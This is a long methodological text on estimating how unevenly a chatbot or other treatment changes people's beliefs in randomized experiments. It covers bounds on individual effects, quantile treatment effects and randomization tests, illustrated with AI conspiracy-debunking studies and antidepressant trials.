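Other experiments support the average effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways among 1,297 people, and debunking still worked in most versions. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, in a test of 955 people, that the effect doesn't depend on participants knowing they are talking to an AI. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the result to antisemitic theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

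The effect is smaller when the AI has less evidence to draw on. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, belief fell about 7 points more after the AI conversation than after an unrelated chat. It fell about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts, so the conversation had an effect beyond that of the facts alone.

### How much the missing control group matters in 2026

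Costello, Pelrine and colleagues left out a control group because earlier studies with this design had found essentially no change in belief among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

This is a reasonable argument about averages. Because participants were randomly assigned, the gap of about 26 points between the two groups' average changes must come from the AI's instructions, even without a control group. Only the split between the two directions is uncertain. If belief would have fallen by 3 points anyway, promoting the theory raised it by about 17 points rather than the recorded 13.6, and arguing against it lowered it by about 9 rather than 12.1.

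The argument is less convincing for people with large recorded changes. A control group can average zero change even if many people in it move a lot, because moves up and down cancel out. Also, most people in the earlier control groups were quite sure of their theory, and the answers of the unsure people in the 2026 experiments may well change more on their own.

Even so, noise would have to be very large to explain changes of 40 points. If the AI had lowered everyone's belief by 12.1 points and the noise had a standard deviation of 12, only about 1% of people would have recorded a fall of 40 or more. The researchers recorded 16%, which would require a standard deviation of 28. Without the scale's upper limit, noise that large would have pushed at least 11% of the 2024 control group below the midpoint, but only 2.4% fell below it. Unless uncertain people's answers fluctuate far more than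 believers' do, the AI must have affected some of the 2026 participants much more than others.

The contrast with the 7% who rose that far when the AI promoted the theory is less reliable. With the same 3-point downward drift, a recorded fall of 40 points would need an effect of only 37 points, while a recorded rise of 40 would need an effect of 43. The two percentages would then be based on different minimum effects, and participants also had unequal room to move up and down the slider.

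Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also argue that participants weren't just being agreeable. They cite earlier evidence that demand effects are not a serious problem in online experiments, and they point to Study 4, in which 1,272 people drafted social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theory, belief rose by 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in its favor rose by only about 9 percentage points, a rise that could be due to chance. Participants trying to please the researchers should have raised both answers. This is some reassurance, although it is easier to move a slider than to say one would publicly share a dubious claim.

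Adding a third group to the same experiment would resolve most of the remaining questions. Its members would rate a theory they were unsure about before and after an unrelated chat. The results would show whether such ratings tend to rise or fall, and how many people move 40 points without any attempt to persuade them.

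## Comparing whole outcome distributions between groups

Researchers can compare the full distribution of final ratings in the treated and control groups, not just the averages. If a chatbot adds the same number of points to everyone's rating, the two distributions will have the same shape and spread, apart from chance. A difference in shape or spread beyond chance therefore means that the chatbot affected some people more than others. But very unequal effects can also leave both unchanged, so finding no difference doesn't show that the chatbot affected everyone equally.

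### Quantile treatment effects

Researchers compare the two groups' final ratings at the same percentile. If a quarter of the control group ends at or below 35 and a quarter of the treated group ends at or below 38, the quantile treatment effect at the 25th percentile is 3 points. Repeating this at other percentiles shows where in the range the groups differ most.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) describes an experiment with 445 people in which a job programme raised average earnings by about $1,790. The quantile treatment effect was zero at the 10th percentile, $1,040 at the median and $2,780 at the 90th percentile. These figures don't show that the programme did most for the people with the best prospects, because the people near the 90th percentile of the treated group might have earned very little without it.

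To calculate a quantile treatment effect, the analyst finds the same percentile in each group and then subtracts. Questions about individuals usually call for a percentile of the individual effects, such as the median, which would require subtracting each person's two ratings first and then finding the percentile. The order matters for medians and other percentiles, but not for averages.

Suppose four people would rate a claim 20, 40, 60 and 80 without the chatbot, and 24, 44, 64 and 84 with it, in some order. The table shows two ways this could happen.

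| Rating without the chatbot | Everyone moves equally | Effect | One person moves far | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | +4 | 84 | +64 |
| 40 | 44 | +4 | 24 | −16 |
| 60 | 64 | +4 | 44 | −16 |
| 80 | 84 | +4 | 64 | −16 |

Every quantile treatment effect is 4 in both cases. The median individual effect is +4 in the first case and −16 in the second, where three of the four people moved away from the chatbot's position. A larger sample would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same set of final ratings.

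This doesn't matter for some decisions. Someone choosing between treating everybody and treating nobody, like the ministry in the earlier drug example, needs only the two outcome distributions, as Athey and Imbens point out.

### When people keep their rank

Quantile treatment effects equal individual effects if treatment leaves people in the same order, an assumption called rank invariance, because the same person is then at each percentile with or without treatment. Under this assumption, everyone in the four-person example moved 4 points.

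The assumption that participants keep their rank order is reasonable for beliefs when effects are small relative to the differences between people. A conversation about taxes that moves everyone by 2 to 6 points will rarely move a firm opponent past a firm supporter. The assumption is less reasonable in the conspiracy experiments, where differences between the theories would reorder participants even if everyone were equally persuadable.

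A bigger problem is that rank invariance nearly rules out large shifts by a few people, because someone who moves 40 points usually passes many people who don't move. In the concentrated population, 10% of people move 40 points. If ratings without the chatbot follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, a mover who would have been at the median ends up around the 90th percentile. The quantile treatment effects are then about 1.5 points at the 10th percentile, 3 at the median and 8 at the 90th. An analyst who assumed rank invariance would conclude that nearly everyone moved by a few points, even though 90% of people did not move at all.

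Initial ratings can partly show whether the chatbot changed people's rank order. Without persuasion, people who start near the bottom usually finish near the bottom. If they do so in the control group but end up scattered throughout the treated group's ranking, the chatbot changed the order. Finding no scatter is weaker evidence that the order stayed the same, because the chatbot could still have reordered people who started at the same rating.

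### What the spread of ratings can show

Comparing standard deviations is simpler, and readers can often do it from published summary figures. A person's rating with the chatbot is their rating without it plus the individual effect, which statisticians write as τ:

Y(1) = Y(0) + τ

The variance of a sum (variance is the square of the standard deviation) equals the two separate variances plus twice the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Therefore

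Var(Y(1)) − Var(Y(0)) = Var(τ) + 2Cov(Y(0), τ)

Researchers can estimate the left side from the two groups. They want to find Var(τ), the variance of individual effects, on the right side, but they don't know the covariance. The covariance is positive if the people who would have given high ratings anyway gain the most, and negative if they gain the least. Measuring it would require both ratings from the same person.

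The standard deviations still set limits. Since τ is the difference between two ratings, its variance also equals

Var(τ) = SD₁² + SD₀² − 2r × SD₁ × SD₀

where SD₁ and SD₀ are the standard deviations with and without the chatbot, and r is the correlation between people's two ratings. Nobody knows r, but it must lie between −1 and 1. Putting in those two values gives

|SD₁ − SD₀| ≤ SD(τ) ≤ SD₁ + SD₀

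The table applies this to two examples. The first uses raw final ratings, and the second uses the errors from predicting each person's final rating from their first. A correlation of about 0.92 between first and final ratings would be enough to cut the standard deviation from 25 to 10.

| Spread of individual effects, in points | Raw ratings: control 25, treated 27 | Adjusted ratings: control 10, treated 15 |
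|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 2 | 5 |
| If effects are unrelated to the control rating | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Highest if r is not negative | 36.8 | 18.0 |
| Highest possible | 52 | 25 |

The adjusted limits are much narrower, but they cover only the variation in effects that first ratings do not predict, as Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2017) explain in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*. If people with high or low first ratings tend to move further, the total variation is larger. They also argue that r is unlikely to be negative after such an adjustment. If r is not negative, the upper limit falls from 25 points to 18.

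Using the whole distributions can narrow the limits further. Aronow, Green and Lee (2014), in *Sharp Bounds on the Variance in Randomized Experiments*, reanalysed a fundraising experiment in which a gay rights organisation phoned 1,561 people. Some callers added a sentence revealing their own sexual orientation. Based on the standard deviations alone, the spread across people in that sentence's effect on donations could be anywhere from about $2 to $17. The full distributions narrow this range to roughly $4.50 to $12.50.

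Assuming that effects are unrelated to the control rating narrows the possible spread of effects much further, to a single value. The covariance is then zero, so the spread in the adjusted example is √(15² − 10²), or 11.2 points. But this assumption is doubtful on a slider, where someone who would have answered 95 in the control group can rise by only 5 points.

Even the exact spread of individual effects would not show who moved. It is 12 points in the concentrated population and 11.1 in the mixed one, where 30% of people move up 20 points and 20% move down 10. If the effects were independent of the control ratings, the shape of the treated ratings would help distinguish the two populations. With bell-shaped control ratings and an adjusted standard deviation of 10, the treated ratings would have a long upper tail in the concentrated population and be nearly symmetrical in the mixed one.

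Adjustment also reduces the number of participants a study needs. In the concentrated population, independent effects would raise the raw standard deviation from 25 to 27.7, and a study would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With adjusted ratings, the standard deviation would rise from 10 to 15.6, and about 60 people in each group would be enough.

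### Testing whether the effect is the same for everyone

An analyst could subtract the average effect from every treated rating, then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test described earlier to check whether the treated and control distributions match. But the average effect is itself an estimate, and the test's usual thresholds don't account for this. When Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014) simulated constant effects in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, this test wrongly detected varying effects in 12% to 45% of samples with skewed outcomes, when the error rate should have been 5%.

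Their solution uses the random assignment itself:

1. Choose a candidate for the constant effect, such as 4 points.
2. Fill in everyone's missing rating by adding 4 to each control rating and subtracting 4 from each treated one.
3. Reassign people to the two groups at random thousands of times, and record how often the groups differ in shape at least as much as the real ones did. This share is the p-value.
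4. Repeat for every candidate in a 99.9% confidence interval for the average effect, keep the largest p-value and add 0.001.

The difference in shape between two groups' outcome distributions can be measured by the ratio of their variances, the widest gap between their curves after aligning them, or how much the quantile treatment effects vary.

Ding and colleagues applied the test to 3,586 children in an experiment on Head Start, an American preschool programme. They rejected the hypothesis that the programme changed every child's vocabulary score by the same amount (p = 0.03, or 0.005 after adjusting for the children's characteristics). They still rejected a constant effect within groups after allowing it to differ by age, by whether the child was learning two languages and by earlier academic skills. So the effect also varied within those groups, but the test doesn't show why, or how many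 children gained a lot.

Small studies will often miss effects that vary between people. In simulations with bell-shaped outcomes, the test detected varying effects 93% of the time with 400 people when the effects' standard deviation was half that of the control outcomes. When it was a fifth, the test detected them only 52% of the time, even with 800 people. The simulations also made detection easier by having the effect grow in step with the control outcome. In that case, effects with half the standard deviation of the control outcomes raise the treated group's standard deviation by 50%, whereas equally variable effects that are independent of the control outcome would raise it by only 12%.

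Whether effects appear to vary also depends on the scale. Moving from 50 to 54 and moving from 94 to 98 are both 4 points on a slider, but the second move is about seven times as large in log-odds, a common scale for probabilities. Ding and colleagues prove that if one group is higher at every percentile, the scale can be stretched so that the two distributions differ by a constant shift. Effects that vary in slider points may therefore not vary in strength of belief.

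### Equal spreads and the ends of the scale

No test of this kind could detect the unequal effects in the four-person example, because the set of treated ratings is exactly the set of control ratings with 4 added to each. The individual effects have a variance of 1,200, and their covariance with the control ratings is −600. Twice the covariance cancels the variance of the effects, so both groups have the same standard deviation.

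This cancellation can happen when people fall into two camps. Suppose everyone rates a claim either 20 or 80, and a chatbot raises the share at 80 from 45% to 55%. The standard deviation is 29.8 points in both groups. The average rises by 6 points, but nobody can have moved by that amount, since the only possible moves are 60 points up or down. Comparing standard deviations misses this, but it shows up in the quantile treatment effects, which are 60 points between the 45th and 55th percentiles and zero everywhere else.

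The limits of a rating slider can also distort the comparison. If control ratings are 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the chatbot would raise each by 20, the recorded ratings are 90, 100, 100 and 100. The quantile treatment effects are 20, 20, 10 and 0, and the standard deviation falls from 11.2 to 4.3. With a large enough sample, a test would reject a constant effect, although the chatbot may have shifted everyone's underlying belief by the same amount. The ceiling can also hide real differences between people who end at 100.

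About 30% of people in the job programme data earned nothing, so the 10th percentile of earnings was zero in both groups. The quantile effect at that percentile was therefore zero, which shows only that more than a tenth of each group had no earnings. In persuasion studies, analysts should be similarly cautious about percentiles where many people answer 0 or 100.

### The dispute over antidepressants

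Psychiatrists have debated the same problem using far more data. Antidepressants lower depression scores by only about 2 points more than placebo on the 52-point Hamilton scale. Many doctors believe this small average combines large benefits for some patients with little or no benefit for others.

Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, compared the spread of outcomes on drug and placebo in 222 trials with 61,144 patients. The ratio of the standard deviations was 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for changes in score. They concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume the average effect applies to each patient. Varying effects could also produce equal spreads if the covariance happened to cancel the added variation, but they thought this unlikely.

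*On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) also found a ratio of 1.00 (uncertainty range 0.98 to 1.02) in 169 trials with 58,687 patients. It then calculated how much variation a ratio of 1.02 would allow, which depends almost entirely on the correlation between a patient's improvement on placebo and the extra effect of the drug.

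| Correlation | Largest spread of drug effects | If patients either respond or don't |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 15.5 points | 21% gain 9.7 points |
| −0.4 | 6.5 points | 38% gain 5.2 points |
| 0 | 1.5 points | 72% gain 2.8 points |
| +0.4 | 0.4 points | 92% gain 2.2 points |

Volkmann and colleagues consider a near-constant effect the simplest explanation, and the arithmetic gives them some support. If the spread of drug effects were 6.5 points, the correlation would have to fall between about −0.45 and −0.40 to keep the ratio within 0.98 to 1.02, which would be a strange coincidence without a reason. But the two-camp example suggests a possible reason. If patients mostly either recover or stay ill, and the drug helps some recover who otherwise wouldn't, the spreads can easily match.

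The choice of ratio also matters. Another team used the same dataset but divided each standard deviation by the group's average improvement, and concluded that effects do vary. This method assumes that the spread grows in proportion to the average, but Volkmann and colleagues found that a 10% larger average improvement went with a spread only about 1% larger. A similar reversal occurred with antipsychotics. According to *Understanding variability*, researchers first reported that, in data from 17,202 patients, responses varied less on the drugs than on placebo. They later reported the opposite, after dropping an assumption that drug and placebo effects were positively correlated.

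*Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials* (Siegel, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) raised the strongest objection to relying on standard deviations. It compared drug and placebo patients percentile by percentile and measured how much the gap varied. The gap varied more than expected from chance in a trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine (p = 0.034) and in two trials of dasotraline for binge eating, even though the standard deviations on drug and placebo were nearly equal. Most of the researchers worked for the drug company Sumitomo Pharma America.

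The binge-eating result is more convincing because it appeared in both trials. The venlafaxine result is weak because the team tested 23 drug groups and should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. They also assumed bell-shaped outcomes when calculating p-values. When outcomes have two peaks, as the placebo group in the first binge-eating trial seemed to, percentiles between the peaks vary more from sample to sample, so a constant effect can look variable. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a doctor could tell patients that half of those who start venlafaxine gain about 4 points and half gain nothing beyond placebo. That advice depends on rank invariance, because the data show only gaps between percentiles.

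Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, state this assumption explicitly. They used data on 57,313 people with severe depression from 232 trials. At the 55th percentile, symptoms improved by 52.0% on antidepressants and 38.5% on placebo, a quantile effect of 13.5 percentage points. The effect was only 2.8 points at the 95th percentile and 4.5 at the 5th. If patients would rank roughly the same on the drug as on placebo, nearly everyone benefits a little, and those who would have done moderately well on placebo benefit most.

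An earlier team had fitted overlapping groups to the same trials and inferred that about 15% of patients respond strongly to the drug itself. Meyerson and colleagues suspect that those groups are a statistical artefact, but allow that the truth may lie between the two accounts. They checked their own assumption by testing whether the drug's effect depended on initial severity. It did not when they measured improvement as a percentage (p > 0.99), but it did when they used points (p = 0.003). Both accounts of whether a few patients benefit greatly remain reasonable.

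### An AI experiment with unequal spreads

The spreads clearly differ in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, the 835-person experiment discussed earlier. The standard deviation of attitude change was 1.32 times as large in the GPT-4 group as in the neutral control group, and 1.61 times as large in the group that talked with the model trained on conspiracy material. The limits apply to changes as well as final ratings, because subtracting a person's first rating from both possible outcomes doesn't change the individual effect.

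If the five groups were about equal in size and the changes followed a bell curve, chance would produce a ratio above roughly 1.16, or an equally extreme one below 1, about 5% of the time. The changes did not follow a bell curve, so the threshold is approximate, but chance is unlikely to explain at least the larger ratio.

GPT-4's average effect was almost exactly zero, but the spread of its effects was at least 0.049 on the study's scale, the gap between the two groups' standard deviations. Unless that gap is due to chance, GPT-4 must have raised some people's ratings and lowered others', as suggested earlier. Some of this movement may be rating noise, if talking with GPT-4 made people answer less consistently.

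The conspiracy-trained model had an average effect of 0.129, with a spread of at least 0.094. If its effects were unrelated to how people would otherwise have changed, the spread was about 0.19. As before, more than one distribution fits that average and a spread of 0.19. The effects could follow a bell curve, with a quarter of people moving away from the model's position, or 31% of people could have moved by 0.42 and nobody else at all.

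## How many people must have been moved, and how many could have been

Nobody can count the people a chatbot moved, but the final answers of the treated and control groups put lower and upper bounds on that number. The bounds require random assignment, but they don't require a theory of who is persuadable or the assumption that people would keep the same rank with or without the conversation. They are often very wide, although a rating taken before the conversation can narrow them a great deal.

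### Won over and put off

Suppose 40% of the control group and 44% of the group that talked to a chatbot end up supporting a policy. The chatbot may have won over some people who would otherwise have opposed the policy, and put off others who would otherwise have supported it. The share it won over must be 4 percentage points larger than the share it put off, so it won over at least 4% of people. It can't have won over more than 44%, because everyone it won over ends up supporting the policy. The share it put off therefore lies between 0% and 40%.

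| | Least movement | Most movement |
|---|---|---|
| Support the policy either way | 40% | 0% |
| Won over | 4% | 44% |
| Put off | 0% | 40% |
| Oppose the policy either way | 56% | 16% |

Both columns produce the same data. They illustrate the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit the share of people for whom any two conditions both hold. If one condition holds for a share p of people and the other for a share q, both hold for at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. Here 60% would oppose the policy without the chatbot and 44% would support it with the chatbot, so the bounds are again 4% and 44%.

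Even when the average effect is zero, the possible number of people affected can range widely. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where half of users click on something under both the old and the new design. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker.

The range is narrow when an outcome is rare in one group. In the first of the 2024 conspiracy experiments, 2.4% of controls and 27.4% of treated participants finished below the midpoint of the belief scale. Sampling error aside, the AI caused between 25% and 27.4% of people to finish there, because at most 2.4% would have finished there anyway.

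### The persuasion rate

In the policy example, 40% of people would have supported the policy anyway, so the chatbot could not win them over. The persuasion rate leaves them out. It is the share of people who hold a view because of a message, among those who would not hold it otherwise. Here it is between 4/60 (6.7%) and 44/60 (73%).

The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced this measure in 2007 to study whether Fox News persuaded Americans to vote Republican. Many people who could get the channel did not watch it, so their formula also adjusts for exposure:

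persuasion rate = (difference in support ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share who would not give support without the message

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2019) shows that this formula does not generally give the persuasion rate of any actual group. The part in brackets measures the effect on people who watch only because the channel is available, but the final division uses a share of the whole population. The result can exceed 100%. Suppose a channel raises support from 40% to 44% and 5% of people watch it. The formula gives 133%. If all of those viewers would otherwise have been opponents, the true rate among them is 80%.

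This problem disappears in a chatbot experiment if everyone assigned to the conversation has it. Jun and Lee show that the persuasion rate is then exactly 4/60, or 6.7%, provided the message turns nobody against the position, because the share persuaded equals the difference between the groups. If 20% of the treated group never open the chat, and the researchers don't know which 20%, the rate could be anywhere from 6.7% to 40% even under that assumption, because nobody knows how those people would have responded.

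The assumption that nobody is put off replaces a range of 6.7% to 73% with a single number, so it needs a good defence, and its plausibility depends on the outcome. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2026) uses it to reanalyse a study of 56 televised election debates in seven countries. The outcome was whether a voter's stated intention matched their eventual vote. A debate might help undecided voters make up their minds, but should rarely confuse people who had already decided. Under this assumption, the estimated persuasion rate is at most about 3%.

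The assumption is harder to defend for chatbots. A model can argue against the position it was told to promote, as in one of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, and some people may react against a pushy argument. Researchers should therefore report 4/60 as the lowest possible persuasion rate unless they have evidence that the chatbot put almost nobody off.

### What a first rating adds

Now suppose the researchers also asked everyone's opinion before the conversation, and 60% were opposed and 40% in favour. The final shares are still 40% and 44% overall, but the researchers can calculate the limits separately for each starting opinion.

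| Opinion at the start | Controls in support at the end | Treated in support at the end | Won over | Put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed (60% of people) | 5% | 10% | 5–10% | 0–5% |
| In favour (40% of people) | 92.5% | 95% | 2.5–7.5% | 0–5% |
| Everyone | 40% | 44% | 4–9% | 0–5% |

Among people who began opposed, the chatbot won over at least 5%, because support ended 5 percentage points higher in the treated group than in the control group. It won over at most 10%, because only 10% of the treated people ended in support. Among people who began in favour, it won over at least 2.5% and at most 7.5%, because only 7.5% would have ended up opposed without it. Weighting these two ranges by the number of people who began on each side gives 4% to 9% of everyone, instead of 4% to 44%. The highest possible persuasion rate falls from 73% to 15%.

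The extreme case described earlier, in which the chatbot turned 40% of people against the policy, required everyone who would have supported the policy without the chatbot to oppose it. The first rating rules this out, because only 5% of the treated people who began in favour ended up opposed.

Kallus proves that this procedure gives the narrowest possible limits for whatever characteristics the researchers have measured. The largest possible share put off is the average, across groups of similar people, of

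min(share of controls in support, share of treated people opposed)

The smallest possible share put off is the average fall in support across the groups, counting a group as zero if its support rose. The exact share would be known only if, in every group, either all the treated people or all the controls gave the same answer.

Measured characteristics can also prove that a treatment harmed someone when the overall average cannot. If treated people who began in favour had ended at 90% support instead of 95%, the chatbot must have put off at least 2.5% of them, or 1% of everyone, even though support rose overall. Kallus found such harm in a French experiment with unemployed people. Compared with standard benefits, both public and private job counselling must have kept some people from finding work within six months. The overall figures alone were consistent with no harm.

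With many small groups, support will fall in some of them by chance, and counting every fall as harm would overstate the harm. To avoid this, Kallus uses one part of the data to predict which people have negative effects and another part to measure those effects. In a randomized experiment, the limits remain valid even if the predictions are poor, at least in large samples, though they are wider.

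### Moves of more than 20 points

Similar reasoning works for slider ratings. Let F₀(y) be the share of people who would end at or below y without the chatbot, and F₁(y) the share who would end at or below y with it. For any distance c,

share moved up by more than c ≥ largest value, over all y, of F₀(y − c) − F₁(y)

The proof takes two steps:

1. Anyone who would end at or below y − c without the chatbot, but above y with it, has moved up by more than c.
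2. At least F₀(y − c) − F₁(y) of people fit this description, because F₀(y − c) meet the first condition and at most F₁(y) of them can fail the second.

Suppose 90% of controls finish at or below 50, and 85% of treated people finish at or below 70. With y = 70 and c = 20, the difference is 5 percentage points, so at least 5% of people must have moved up by more than 20 points. The researcher then repeats the calculation for all other values of y and keeps the largest result.

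There is a matching upper limit. Nobody who ends at or below y with the chatbot, and would have ended at y − c or higher without it, can have moved up by more than c. Therefore

share moved up by more than c ≤ 1 − largest value, over all y, of [F₁(y) − share of controls strictly below y − c]

If 60% of the treated group finish at or below 50 and 15% of controls finish below 30, at most 55% of people can have moved up by more than 20 points.

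These limits are known as the Makarov bounds. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, trace them to a question posed by the mathematician Kolmogorov, which Makarov and Rüschendorf answered independently in the early 1980s. Zhang and Richardson also found that a widely used version of the upper limit is too loose when many people give the same answer, as they do on belief sliders. That version counts controls at or below y − c, rather than only those below it. In the yes/no example, it would put the maximum share of people the chatbot could have won over at 100%, when the true maximum is 44%.

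The bounds are as tight as possible, because for each limit, some set of individual effects that fits the data reaches it or comes arbitrarily close. In the four-person example from the previous section, every treated rating is 4 points higher than a control rating. The lower limit on the share who moved up is 25%, which is reached if one person rises by 64 points and the other three fall by 16. A single set of effects need not reach the limits at 10, 20 and 40 points all at once, and a curve drawn through the lower limits is not itself a possible distribution of effects.

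A first rating helps here too, because researchers can adjust for it as they do when comparing spreads. The table applies this to the three populations with an average effect of 4 points. It assumes a very large sample, bell-shaped control ratings with a standard deviation of 10 after the adjustment, and effects unrelated to those ratings.

| Population | Moved up | Limits from the data | Moved up by more than 15 points | Limits from the data |
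|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100% | 16–100% | 0% | 0–58% |
| Concentrated | 10% | 10–100% | 10% | 5–53% |
| Mixed | 30% | 18–97% | 30% | 0–61% |

Large moves can be proven only in the concentrated population, because its movers end up far above almost everyone in the control group. The mixed population has three times as many large movers, but they moved only 20 points, and most end up at ratings that are common without the chatbot. Without the adjustment for first ratings, the standard deviation would be 25, and the share of people in the concentrated population who must have made large moves would fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The upper limits are of little use in all three cases, since more than half of people could have moved by over 15 points.

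Rating error inflates a simple count of people with large pre–post changes, but not the lower limit, provided ratings are equally noisy in both groups. If a chatbot adds 4 points to everyone's rating, the lower limit on the share moved by more than 20 points is zero, however noisy the ratings are.

The same method gives a rough figure for the 2026 conspiracy experiments. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants recorded a fall in belief of at least 40 points. There was no control group, so the estimate depends on how much beliefs would have changed without the AI. If those changes followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 5% of participants would have recorded a fall of 20 points or more anyway. The AI must then have lowered belief by more than 20 points in at least 11% of participants. If the standard deviation were 20 points, about 16%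 would have recorded a fall of 20 points or more without the AI, and the lower limit would be zero.

### People who would have ended up at a given level

A campaign might want to know whether a chatbot moves firm opponents or mostly reassures people who already agree. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Kaji and Cao, 2025) derives limits on the effect for groups defined by the rating people would have given without the treatment.

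If the lowest fifth of controls average 15 and the lowest fifth of treated people average 22, then the fifth of treated people who would have given the lowest ratings without the chatbot gained at least 7 points on average. They would average 22 if they all stayed in the lowest fifth, and more if the chatbot moved some of them up the ranking. The upper limit on their gain assumes that they all jumped to the top fifth, which is too extreme to be informative. For the fifth who would have given the highest ratings, the upper limit is the useful one, because they can't average more than the treated group's top fifth.

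Such limits can be informative even when the overall average is not. Kaji and Cao reanalysed an experiment that offered microfinance loans in rural Ethiopia. The average effect on the value of households' livestock was 227 birr (about $26), with an uncertainty range of −12 to 470. But the lower limit was clearly above zero for the poorest 30% of households, and for almost every larger group that left out only the richest. The overall average was imprecise because livestock holdings varied so much among the richest households.

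Kaji and Cao also bound the share of each group that gained or lost. In one of their examples, converted here to slider points, the average rating is 5 points higher in the treated group than in the control group (55 versus 50), and the standard deviation is 10 instead of 20. This could happen if a chatbot gave balanced information that drew people toward the middle. Of the 30% of people who would have given the lowest ratings without treatment, at least 80% must have moved up, and of the 10% who would have given the highest, about 80% must have moved down.

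When the group is the whole population, these limits become the Makarov bounds. For a yes/no outcome, they bound the persuasion rate. We cannot identify who is in a group from these limits, although a first rating gives a rough idea.

### Allowing for chance

This section has so far treated the percentages as exact, but a real study estimates them from a limited sample. The Makarov lower limit is especially vulnerable to chance because it uses the largest of many differences, which is often large partly by chance. If two small groups both had the neutral chat, the estimated lower limit would usually still be above zero.

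A family of methods deals with this by using the random assignment itself. Caughey, Dafoe, Li and Miratrix proposed the original version in 2023. It tests a claim such as "the chatbot moved no more than 30 people by over 20 points" as follows:

1. Make the assumptions most favourable to the claim. The 30 treated people with the highest ratings owe them entirely to the chatbot, and it moved every other treated person by exactly 20 points.
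2. Remove these supposed effects. Put the 30 people at the bottom of the ranking, and subtract 20 from every other treated rating.
3. Check whether the treated group still ranks higher than the control group by more than random assignment would usually produce. If so, reject the claim.
4. Repeat with 31 people, then 32, until the test no longer rejects the claim. That number is the lower confidence limit.

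The method works in samples of any size and does not require the ratings to follow a bell curve. Because it uses only ranks, a few extreme answers can't distort it.

*Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (Chen and Li, 2024) explains that the original version was too cautious because it allowed for the possibility that everyone with a large effect was, by chance, assigned to the treated group. In a training experiment with 233 teachers, the original version showed with 90% confidence that at least 88 teachers, or 38%, benefited. But the calculation used evidence only about the 164 teachers who received the training. Since at least 88 of those 164 benefited, and random assignment makes the groups similar, the share among all the teachers was probably above half.

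Chen and Li offer two ways to use this fact. One calculates limits for the treated and control groups separately and then combines them. The other treats the trained teachers as a random sample of all 233 and accounts for chance in which teachers were drawn. With either method, they could show that at least a quarter of the teachers gained 10 points or more, while the original method could only establish a gain of 6.67 points or more for that quarter. The sampling method can give stronger results when treated outcomes are very spread out. When Chen and Li artificially tripled the spread of the trained teachers' scores, they could show that at least 70 teachers had gained using the sampling method, compared with 54 using the other.

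The result also depends on how the test compares ranks. The Wilcoxon statistic gives equal weight to every step in the ranking, while the Stephenson statistic gives extra weight to the top, which helps when a few people gain a lot. Researchers have to choose one before seeing the data, since trying several and reporting the best would exaggerate the evidence. In *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate several such statistics, use the strongest result and correct for having tried more than one. In data from the same teacher experiment, their combined test suggests that about half of the trained teachers benefited, whereas a poorly chosen single statistic would have suggested a small minority.

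*Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (Du and Li, 2026) shows that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the widest gap between two cumulative curves, comes as close as possible to the Makarov limit in large samples. The earlier example shows why. There, 90% of controls finish at or below 50, and 85% of treated people finish at or below 70. To test whether a share s of treated people moved by more than 20 points, the researcher moves the top s of the treated group to the bottom and subtracts 20 from the rest. The share of treated people at or below 50 is now 85% + s, so the gap between the groups is 5% − s, which closes when s reaches the Makarov limit of 5%. The Wilcoxon statistic averages over the whole ranking, so differences elsewhere can mask a gap in one place.

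The method is then to calculate the Makarov lower limit and subtract an allowance for chance. With half the participants in each group, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 2.45 divided by the square root of the total number of participants. The resulting limit applies to people in the treated group.

| Participants | Allowance for chance |
|---|---|
| 400 | 12.2 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 |
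| 2,400 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 |

A study that finds a lower limit of 5% therefore needs more than 2,400 participants to show that the chatbot moved anyone that far. Because estimates vary from study to study, a team that recruited exactly 2,400 would fail about half the time. Adding a control group to the 2026 conspiracy experiment, which had 1,092 people in two groups, would reduce the rough figure of 11% to about 4% if the control group were as large as one of those two.

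In the concentrated population, a study would need about 2,600 people to prove that the chatbot moved anyone by more than 15 points. It would need only about 120 to detect a wider spread of ratings, so showing that a chatbot affected people unequally is much easier than showing how many it moved a long way.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method needs a larger sample partly because its limits must hold for every distance at once. A researcher who chooses a single yes/no question in advance can use an ordinary comparison of two percentages. If support is 40% in one group and 44% in the other, that comparison needs about 1,650 people for the lower limit on the share won over to exceed zero, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method needs about 3,750.

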